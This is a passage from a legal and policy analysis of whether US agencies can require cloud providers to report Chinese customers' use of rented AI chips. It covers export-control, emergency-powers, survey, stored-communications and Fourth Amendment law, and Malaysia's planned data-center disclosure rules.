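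One part of ECRA plainly covers services. It lets BIS control what US persons do anywhere in the world in support of certain activities, even if they ship nothing. The original list included nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services. In December 2022 Congress widened the last item to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services." In July 2024 BIS proposed rules to use the wider power.

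Under the change, a Chinese police agency that rents chips in Virginia to analyze surveillance video could count as a security service, even if it has nothing to do with military intelligence. BIS could write a rule requiring American cloud providers to get a license for such rentals and to report requests for them.

The power would not cover the Chengdu company's commercial language model unless the company was supporting one of the listed activities, and it would not bind an American provider's separately incorporated Malaysian subsidiary. BIS could argue that it needs a list of all large Chinese customers to find the few with security links. That argument weakens as the customers get smaller, so this power is a poor basis for a national total.

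### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) contains the clearest reporting power of these laws. Its *Presidential authorities* section, 50 U.S.C. 1702, lets the president require any person to keep "a full record" of a covered transaction and provide "complete information" about it. The president can ask for this before, during or after the transaction, which would allow both an early report of a large deal and a later total of chip-hours.

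The power covers dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, as long as the person or the property is under US jurisdiction. It probably covers renting chips to Chinese customers, though a provider might argue that the customer has no interest in a chip the provider owns. The Treasury's sanctions rules have long counted contracts and services as property, and a Chinese customer clearly has an interest in its own contract.

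IEEPA also shields companies from liability for what they do in good faith to follow an order under it, so a customer could not win damages from its provider for reporting a confidential contract. ECRA's enforcement section contains no such protection. But ECRA has a rule keeping reports confidential, and IEEPA's section 1702 does not, so providers reporting under IEEPA would have to rely on other laws or on promises in the reporting rule itself.

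#### Which emergency?

The president can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from abroad. The president must also send Congress a report immediately and an update at least every six months. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

The customer checks in the January 2024 proposal are based on Executive Order 13984, which relies on an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in April 2015. The order does not require Commerce to collect data on chip-hours, and renting chips to train an ordinary language model is not a cyberattack.

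Commerce could therefore revive the customer checks under this order, but because Executive Order 14110 has been revoked, it would need a new instruction from the president to require either kind of report on Chinese use. The president might not need to declare a new emergency if the one President Biden declared in August 2023, in Executive Order 14105, is still in force. That emergency concerns China's progress in technologies that could strengthen its military and intelligence services, including advanced chips and AI. Chinese companies' use of rented AI chips fits it much better than the emergency over cyberattacks.

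The government has also already used IEEPA to require reports on transactions involving Chinese AI, though from investors rather than cloud providers. Under Executive Order 14105, the Treasury required American investors from January 2025 to report certain investments in Chinese AI developers, including some whose models took more than 10^23 operations to train. It banned investments involving models that took more than 10^25.

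Rules under IEEPA also require some regular reports, though a half-yearly report on Chinese customers would be new. Banks and other companies that hold property frozen under US sanctions must report it to the Treasury every September. Under a Justice Department rule on Americans' sensitive data, some US companies that are at least 25 percent owned by Chinese or other restricted persons must file annual reports on restricted transactions involving cloud computing.

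#### Data centers abroad and the exceptions

The president could probably use IEEPA to make American cloud companies hand over their foreign subsidiaries' records. The law lets the president demand any records in a person's "custody or control," and an American company can usually obtain its Malaysian subsidiary's bills. The January 2024 proposal left these subsidiaries out, but a new order could include them.

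A Malaysian company with no American owners or offices would be much harder to compel to report. Its chips might still give the United States some jurisdiction, but an American court could not easily enforce an order against it. BIS would do better to require a report before the company could receive more chips.

The president cannot use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "informational materials." In 2020 federal judges blocked Commerce restrictions on TikTok partly because of these limits. A cloud provider might argue that the data and trained models its customers send across borders are informational materials.

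This argument would be stronger against a ban than against a reporting requirement. Telling Commerce how many B200s the Chengdu company rented does not stop the company from sending or receiving anything. A provider could still claim that the reports regulate indirectly, especially if they discouraged customers, but it would have to show how counting chips restricts the flow of information.

#### The Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs

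In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports, and the majority held that regulating them does not include taxing them.

The case concerned tariffs, not reports. The importers relied mainly on the fact that IEEPA never mentions tariffs. A provider could not make the same argument against a reporting requirement, because IEEPA describes the reporting power at length. A report also would not raise revenue, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

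The ruling could still affect reporting indirectly. The president may demand reports only while using IEEPA's other powers, so a court that read those powers more narrowly might also limit the reports. This risk seems small for cloud rentals, because one of those powers is to "investigate" transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and reports serve a similar purpose.

### The Defense Production Act

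The September 2024 proposal to require reports from AI developers relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (50 U.S.C. 4555). That section lets the president require information and reports from any person to carry out the Act, without declaring an emergency. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

Commerce kept this power when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, because an older order, Executive Order 13603 of 2012, gives the department responsibility for such studies. BIS has used these studies to ask about China before. In January 2024, it began surveying how American companies use older types of chips, including those made in China.

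An aggregate report could fit this power if Commerce made it about American computing capacity. If a war or other crisis suddenly increased the military's need for AI chips, the government would want to know how many chips were in American data centers and how many of those were reserved by Chinese companies. Commerce could ask each provider for its total capacity and the share that Chinese customers use.

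The same reasoning works poorly for a data center in Malaysia, which is not obviously part of American industry. It also works poorly for reports on individual deals, because Commerce can measure how much computing capacity the Pentagon could use in an emergency without knowing that the Chengdu company is training a language model.

Before officials send out a survey under Section 705, someone with authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Commerce could probably meet the second requirement now, since BIS's enforcement staff apparently had no count of remote use in August. That might become harder if BIS collected data on chip-hours through license conditions.

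The law does not forbid repeated reports, and the September 2024 proposal would have required them every quarter. But a study has a defined purpose and normally ends. The longer Commerce kept collecting the same figures, the more easily a provider could argue that the study had become a permanent monitoring system. Commerce could reduce this risk by setting a time limit, such as two years, and then deciding whether it needed another study.

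Officials may not publish confidential answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defense. An official who discloses them illegally faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company or person that willfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalty. A large cloud company could easily afford $10,000, so a possible court order or criminal case against an executive would matter much more.

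#### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. In 2018, Congress renewed it until September 30, 2025. Section 705 allows the president to collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." Even without another renewal, this power appears to last until September 30, 2027. Any later renewal would extend it.

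A company could dispute this by arguing that the two extra years expired too, because the expiry clause, 50 U.S.C. 4564(a), also applies to section 705. That reading would leave the words "two years thereafter" with no effect, which courts generally try to avoid. Commerce would still be wise to check the current expiry date before starting a survey that might end up in court.

The president has a nearly identical power under 10 U.S.C. 4818, *Data collection authority of President*. It supports several chapters of defense law on the industries that supply the military, and it also requires the scope of an inquiry to be defined in advance. It might serve as a fallback if the Defense Production Act lapsed, but Commerce would have to tie its questions to the military programs in those chapters, which have little to do with chip rentals to Chinese companies.

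### Surveys of trade in services

Commerce's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates economic growth and the trade balance, already surveys American companies on how much they earn from selling cloud services to foreigners. Companies must respond under the International Investment and Trade in Services Survey Act, which begins at 22 U.S.C. 3101.

BEA's quarterly services survey has a category for cloud computing and data storage. American companies must respond if they sell more than $6 million a year of the services the survey covers to foreigners, or buy more than $4 million from them. They report their sales to each foreign country in dollars. BEA also conducts a larger survey every five years.

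This is the nearest thing to an existing aggregate report, but it would miss most of what officials want to know:

- The figures are in dollars and include ordinary storage and computing, so they do not show how many AI chips customers used.
- Companies list the country of the foreign customer, so the Chengdu company's Singapore subsidiary counts under Singapore.
- A rental by an American provider's Malaysian subsidiary is not a sale from the United States. BEA collects information on such subsidiaries in other surveys, but not on their Chinese customers' use of controlled chips.
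- A Malaysian company that rents out its own chips does not have to answer at all.

BEA could fix the first two problems by adding questions about chip-hours and each customer's ultimate parent. It would need OMB's approval for the new form, but not an emergency. It already collects sensitive figures from large companies and combines them without revealing any one company's business.

The law lets officials use the answers only for statistical or analytical purposes, except in cases against companies that break the survey rules, so BIS could not use a provider's answer to prove that the provider had violated export controls. BEA also cannot publish a figure that would reveal an individual company's answer, and it withholds many figures for this reason. For example, if only two American providers rented B200s to Chinese customers, each could subtract its own number from a published total to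 learn the other's.

Some of these limits would help an aggregate report, because providers would have less reason to understate their Chinese business if they knew that BIS could not use their answers against them. Officials deciding whether to restrict rentals mainly need the total, which the law allows BEA to calculate. But the same survey could not support a transaction report, because officials would want to act on what they learned about a particular customer.

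### Can export law cover a rental?

The November 2026 rule assumes that ECRA already lets BIS require licenses for large remote rentals abroad. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and the answer would also affect any reports that BIS required as a condition of those licenses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that the rule controls chips, which ECRA clearly covers. A supplier that exports 2,000 B200s to Malaysia ships goods across a border, and BIS has often required licenses because of what a buyer planned to do with an exported item. BIS therefore describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls." The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

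On this view, the rule does not contradict BIS's 2009 advisory opinion. A cloud provider can export nothing to its customer, as BIS said then, even though the chipmaker exports chips to the provider. BIS had already treated the provider's customers as relevant to such exports in its May 2025 policy statement, which made training models for Chinese companies a red flag for suppliers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*.

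According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to regulate the service of providing computing power as well as the chips, and BIS may lack authority for parts of it. A foreign operator that already has its chips may need a license only because it signed a new customer.

ECRA's wording also supports this side. Congress explicitly controlled services in the provision on US persons, and limited that control to weapons and military or security support. A court could infer that Congress did not mean to control other services, especially those that foreign companies provide to each other.

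BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it and the bill's sponsors thought BIS needed new power. According to Latham & Watkins, the Act would add remote access to the parts of ECRA that list what the government may control and license. Congress would seem to have little reason to add it if ECRA already covered it.

This is good evidence of what BIS and the sponsors thought, but it does not settle what ECRA means. Courts are usually reluctant to draw conclusions from a bill that has not passed, because bills can fail for many reasons. The Act would also still have a purpose on BIS's reading, because it would give BIS power over chips in Virginia and over software that customers use online, neither of which the November rule covers.

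The strength of BIS's case varies with what has happened to the chips.

| Situation | Argument for BIS | Argument against BIS |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships B200s to Malaysia for rental to the Chengdu company | The shipment is an export, and BIS can consider its intended use | The rule is really aimed at the rental, which BIS used to treat as an unregulated service |
| A Malaysian operator signs the Chengdu company after its chips have arrived | A change of use within a country is an in-country transfer | The same company still owns and runs the chips in the same building |
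| An operator has rented the same chips to the Chengdu company since 2025 | BIS says its 2023 requirement already covered majority users | Nothing has moved or changed since the new rule, and the 2023 rule did not mention rentals |
| A provider rents out chips in Virginia | The chips are subject to the EAR | There is no export, reexport or in-country transfer |

BIS has a fairly strong case in the first situation and a reasonable one in the second. In the third, it has to defend a reading of the 2023 rule that few companies seem to have known about. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly include computing that a data center delivers as a service, and criticizes BIS for making the prohibition retroactive. BIS does not claim that the November rule applies to Virginia.

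*Learning Resources* could help BIS's opponents, although it concerned a different statute. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance. A cloud company could argue that BIS is claiming a major new power under an old law after years of telling the industry that the law did not apply. BIS could reply that Congress gave it broad power over exports of sensitive technology and that it is using that power for its usual purpose.

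A court may not decide the matter soon. ECRA exempts BIS's rules from the usual form of judicial review, so a company that sued would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, which is difficult. The company could also wait until BIS tried to fine it, then raise the argument in its defense. Many data center operators would prefer to do neither, because they need BIS's permission to buy more chips.

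### Why a report is easier to defend than a license

BIS can defend a reporting requirement by showing only that it needs the information to enforce ECRA, whereas defending the license requirement means showing that supplying or changing access to a chip falls within its power over exports, reexports and transfers. Congress explicitly gave BIS the power to collect information for enforcement, and BIS can use that power before it knows whether anyone has broken a rule.

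Even if BIS could not require a Malaysian operator with 5,000 B200s to get a license to rent them out, it could still forbid the operator to send the chips to China or to let a Chinese military-intelligence agency use them. A report of who used how many chips, and for how long, would help BIS enforce both bans. If the operator reported customers for only 2,000 of the chips, BIS might ask whether it still had the other 3,000.

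A reporting requirement also interferes much less with the operator's business, because the operator can keep renting chips to the Chengdu company. A judge who hesitated to let BIS control a large part of the cloud market might be more willing to let it collect data on that market's size.

The 2009 opinion is a bigger problem for reports than for licenses, because a reporting rule would reverse BIS's advice that cloud providers need not ask about customers' nationality. BIS can change its position if it explains why. It can also add new duties, since the opinion described those in the rules at the time. But BIS would have to address the opinion openly, because providers have relied on it for years.

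BIS should also avoid a report that works like a license. If a provider had to file 60 days before a rental and wait for BIS to respond, a court might reasonably treat the filing as a request for permission. A report due after each half-year would not have this problem.

For data centers abroad, BIS could probably require either kind of report under ECRA, though it would struggle to make a foreign company comply except by withholding chips. For data centers in Virginia, its authority is less certain, particularly to require a total that includes every commercial customer. IEEPA would supply the missing authority if the president issued a suitable order. BIS is used to relying on both laws, and its January 2026 rule lists them among the legal authorities for the regulations it amended. But citing IEEPA would not be enough to require a new report without a declared emergency that fits it.

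The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about Virginia if Congress passed it, because BIS could then regulate remote access and therefore demand information about it.

| Legal basis | Reports on large transactions | Reports of total use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA's information power | Probably yes abroad, less certain in Virginia | Probably yes abroad, doubtful in Virginia | BIS must tie the questions to enforcement |
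| Conditions on ECRA licenses | Yes | Yes, but only for license holders | The license requirement could fail in court |
| ECRA's controls on US persons | Yes, for customers with weapons, military, security or intelligence links | No | Most commercial customers fall outside it |
| IEEPA | Yes | Yes | It needs a suitable emergency and a new order, and independent foreign providers are hard to reach |
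| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Poor fit | Possible for data centers in the United States | The survey must concern American industry's ability to support defense, and the Act expires without renewal |
| Services-trade surveys | No | Yes for sales from the United States, if BEA adds questions | Officials can use the answers only for statistics and analysis |
| Remote Access Security Act | Yes, if it passes and BIS writes a rule | Yes, on the same conditions | It is not yet law |

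## Legal limits on collecting customer records

Even an agency with clear power to require reports must comply with other laws that protect customer records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what American cloud providers may tell the government about their customers, and the Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of the providers' own files. Both matter most for data centers in the United States, where BIS's power to require reports is also least certain. They matter less for data centers abroad, but the U.S. government has more trouble enforcing reporting requirements there.

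### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

Section 2702 of the Act (U.S. Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, 2010) bars companies that provide computing services to the public from knowingly giving a government agency any record about a customer. Exceptions include the customer's consent, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and the types of legal process listed in section 2703.

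Several commenters told Commerce that its January 2024 proposal ignored this law. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, argued that providers would violate the Act by filing the proposed training reports. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* also found a direct conflict with section 2702. SIIA (2024) said BIS would have to fix the problem or explain it before issuing a final rule, and CCIA and its co-signers asked how the two laws fit together.

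*The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) made the same objection. Richard Salgado had handled government data requests at Google, and Robert Litt had been general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, so the criticism did not come only from people who distrust surveillance. Commerce never finalized the rule, so it never had to respond.

The objection applies to reports but not to customer checks, because a provider can collect and keep records without giving them to the government. However, according to the text in AGORA, the proposal's annual certifications would also have included details of each account whose owner the provider could not verify, and those details look like customer records too.

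#### Does a reporting rule count as legal process?

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* contains section 2703, which sets different requirements for different records.

| What officials want | What they need without the customer's consent |
|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, network address and means of payment | A subpoena, which can be an administrative one |
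| Session times and durations, length of service and types of service used | A subpoena, which can be an administrative one |
| Chip-hours, size of a training run and security practices | Probably a court order or a warrant |
| Contents of stored communications, which may include training data | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer |

Session times are among the easiest records to obtain, but they do not show how many chips a customer used. "Types of service" might include the chip model, and a court might accept chip-hours as a kind of duration, but the list does not mention quantities.

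To get a court order for other records, officials must show specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. BIS could not meet this test if it only wanted to measure the rental market.

A standing reporting rule is probably not a subpoena, because a subpoena goes to a particular recipient, who can ask a court to cancel it before complying, whereas the rule binds every provider indefinitely. Section 2702 contains an exception for one kind of routine report, which providers send to a national clearinghouse when they find child sexual abuse material. That suggests other routine reports need an exception from Congress as well.

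BIS could reply that ECRA, passed in 2018, lets it require information from anyone subject to that law. But courts are reluctant to find that a general law implicitly overrides an older, more specific one such as the Stored Communications Act. The argument is weaker for IEEPA, which predates that act. IEEPA protects companies that follow orders in good faith, which would help a provider if a customer sued, but the provider could still refuse to report and challenge the rule.

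BIS could instead send each provider a subpoena every six months. That would fit the Act better, but it would reliably produce only the records in the first two rows of the table. Providers might also argue that identical subpoenas to a whole industry are in effect a reporting rule.

Customer consent is a simpler solution. A provider could require Chinese customers to agree to reports as a condition of renting controlled chips, and BIS could require such agreements as a license condition. BSA's proposal that customers report their own use would avoid the problem, because section 2702 restricts only providers.

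#### Are rented chips covered?

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines a "remote computing service" as computer storage or processing that a company provides to the public over an electronic communications system. Ordinary chip rentals fit this definition well, but a colocation company, which supplies space and power for a customer's own chips, probably falls outside it because it does no processing for the customer.

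The words "to the public" could also exclude some large deals. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company that gave its contractor access to its internal email system was not serving the public. The government might make the same argument about a provider that builds a cluster for a single tenant, but it would be weak against a company such as Oracle, which sells cloud services to anyone who can pay.

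The Act probably protects customers regardless of nationality. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Act protected an Indian citizen's emails on American servers. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia could make a similar claim.

#### Why a total is safer

Section 2702 protects information about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service. If a provider reports a total of 52 million chip-hours for 60 Chinese customers, the figure does not show how much any one of them used. American cloud companies already report their sales by country to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and apparently no one treats those totals as protected customer records.

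This reasoning fails when a row of the return covers only one customer, as in the earlier example of Aolani and ByteDance. If a row covered two customers and its figure became public, each could work out the other's use. BIS could require providers to combine any row with fewer than, say, five customers with another row, but this would hide detail at sites where one company dominates.

The column for the largest number of chips available to any one customer is also harder to defend, because it describes a single customer even without a name. BIS could ask for a size band, such as 1,000 to 5,000 chips, but that would still describe one customer. It would be safer to obtain consent for that column or leave it out.

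#### How the November rule avoids the problem

The Act lets providers share customer records, other than the contents of communications, with anyone outside the government. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center gives information about its customer checks to its chip supplier, and BIS can ask the supplier for it. A chipmaker does not provide the data center's computing service, so section 2702 probably does not stop it from answering BIS. A customer could object that the supplier is only passing records to the government, but the supplier also has its own reason to collect them, to find out whether it needs a license.

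### Three constitutional cases

Chinese customers would struggle to bring a Fourth Amendment challenge themselves. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no protected privacy interest in the bank's records of his account. It later held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property in Mexico. A U.S. cloud provider would have a better case because it would be defending its own business records.

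The government's best precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold rules that required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The banks were parties to the transactions, and the government had asked for specific, relevant information. Justice Powell warned in a separate opinion that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

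In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Los Angeles requirement that hotels show their guest records to any police officer on demand. Owners who refused risked six months in jail, and the Court ruled against the requirement because they had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The hotels did not challenge the city's requirement that they keep records of guests' names, addresses, payment methods and other details.

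*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) concerned the law most similar to a cloud reporting rule. New York required home-rental platforms to report every month on all their listings in the city, including each host's name and address, the number of days rented and the fees. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect because it required platforms to hand over records in bulk, without suspicion of particular hosts and without prior review. The law also required platforms to obtain their hosts' consent, but that was not enough because the platforms had rights in their own records. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

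#### Applying them to cloud reports

A transaction report with a high threshold resembles the bank reports. The provider takes part in the rental and already knows the customer, the chips and the price. The January 2024 proposal went further than the bank reports by covering a customer's security practices and past incidents. A report with a threshold low enough to cover nearly every Chinese customer would be more like New York's law.

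An aggregate report would also cover every Chinese customer, but the provider would add up the sales itself and give the government only the totals. *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) supports this kind of demand. The Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require salt companies to file reports showing how they were complying with a court order, and wrote that agencies may check that corporations obey the law. An aggregate report is therefore easier to defend than a list of customers.

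Either rule should let providers object before they face penalties. ECRA's exemption from the usual judicial review makes this more important, because a provider that cannot easily challenge the rule in advance can more plausibly compare itself to the hotel owners in *Patel*. BIS could let a provider withhold a disputed item without a fine until a court decides whether to enforce a subpoena for it.

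Later cases tend to support narrow reporting rules. New York settled with Airbnb in 2020 and replaced monthly reports with quarterly ones that left out homes rented for only a few days. In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), an appeals court rejected a rider's challenge to a rule that made scooter companies send location data, without riders' names, to the city. In December 2025, another appeals court upheld the federal law on disclosing company owners against a broad Fourth Amendment challenge. None of these cases involved cloud computing, and *Sanchez* concerned a rider's rights, not a company's.

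### Keeping the reports secret

ECRA's confidentiality rule also helps BIS refuse Freedom of Information Act requests. In *Wisconsin Project v. Department of Commerce* (2003), a federal appeals court let Commerce withhold export license information under a similar provision in an earlier law. Federal employees who disclose confidential business information without authorization can go to prison for up to a year.

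Hackers could steal the reports even if the law keeps them secret. The Global Network Initiative warned that the customer records that providers had to keep would attract cyberattacks and government demands. Under the January proposal, providers would have to protect those records with measures such as encryption, but Commerce's own systems have also been vulnerable. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the Commerce Secretary's email. Such hackers could use a file of named customers to learn which Chinese companies American officials were watching. Totals would be less useful to them, though a competitor might want each provider's figures.

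### Fast rules and temporary approvals

ECRA's exemption from the usual rulemaking procedure lets BIS issue a reporting rule quickly, but the rule would still have to comply with the Stored Communications Act, the Fourth Amendment and the Paperwork Reduction Act.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, OMB can approve an urgent information request for up to 180 days. BIS could use an urgent approval to collect one half-yearly return while it sought regular approval, which lasts at most three years. To renew a regular approval, BIS would have to show that the information was still useful. This would give it a reason to check whether anyone was using the totals.

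### What Washington can demand abroad

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers to produce records they control in response to valid legal process, even when the records are outside the United States (18 U.S.C. § 2713). A subpoena to an American company could therefore cover billing records at a data center in Johor, but it could still obtain only the kinds of records that section 2703 allows.

The Stored Communications Act probably does not stop a Malaysian company with no American owner or office from reporting to the U.S. government. Making the company report is difficult, and BIS's main leverage for doing so is still the supply of chips.

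Washington can also cut off a foreign company's access to American technology. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that the Trump administration has blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several Megaspeed affiliates. The threat of losing access works less well on a company that already has all the chips it wants than on one that needs more.

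#### Conflicts with foreign law

A foreign operator may have promised to keep its customers' names secret. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), MBSB Research analyst Royce Tan says most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements. Tan adds that colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the computing power. Operators can add reporting clauses to new contracts, but for existing ones they may need the customer's permission.

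Privacy laws in Malaysia and the European Union mainly protect information about individuals, so they would rarely prevent a provider from reporting chip-hours by country. They could, however, restrict sending the US government the names and phone numbers of a customer's owners. Allison and Triolo warned that American customer checks could give European activists another reason to challenge the legal arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

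China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. The law would not normally cover a Malaysian provider's own bills, but it could obstruct BSA's idea of having Chinese customers report directly to the US government, especially if BIS used the reports for enforcement.

American law offers providers only limited help with such conflicts. Under Section 2703, providers can ask a court to cancel a demand that would make them break certain foreign laws, but only if the demand is for the contents of communications and the foreign country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Malaysia and China have no such agreement.

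### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia may collect some of the information itself. On November 12, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced a plan to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. The government also wants to know where each data center is and which companies are behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 have begun operating.

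Johari later limited the disclosure to chips under US export controls. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027, so the law will probably not be in force by February 17, when existing operators will need US licenses for large Chinese rentals. The trade ministry is gathering customer information but does not yet have operators' details on customers based in China.

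Import and power figures can't reliably show how many chips are running at a site. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and a B200 as 1,000 watts, and says actual consumption varies. If B200s, like H100s, need about twice their rated power in practice, the 10 megawatts that run about 7,000 H100s could instead run 5,000 B200s, which would provide about 60 percent more TPP. Chips may also sit in storage for months after import.

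American providers could probably file these disclosures in Malaysia without breaking the Stored Communications Act, because the Act's definition of "governmental entity" covers only federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Johari has said that Malaysia would give American officials information about particular facilities on request. If Malaysia also collected data on chip-hours by customers' ultimate parent companies, the American government could receive totals without imposing a reporting duty on Malaysian companies. Customers might challenge an arrangement that used Malaysia only to get around American law, but sharing national totals would carry little risk.

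For now, Malaysia is asking the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on December 1. BIS should be able to compile much of the list for new shipments from license applications and monthly reports. Those records are confidential under ECRA, so the Commerce Secretary might first have to decide that giving Malaysia the names is in the national interest.
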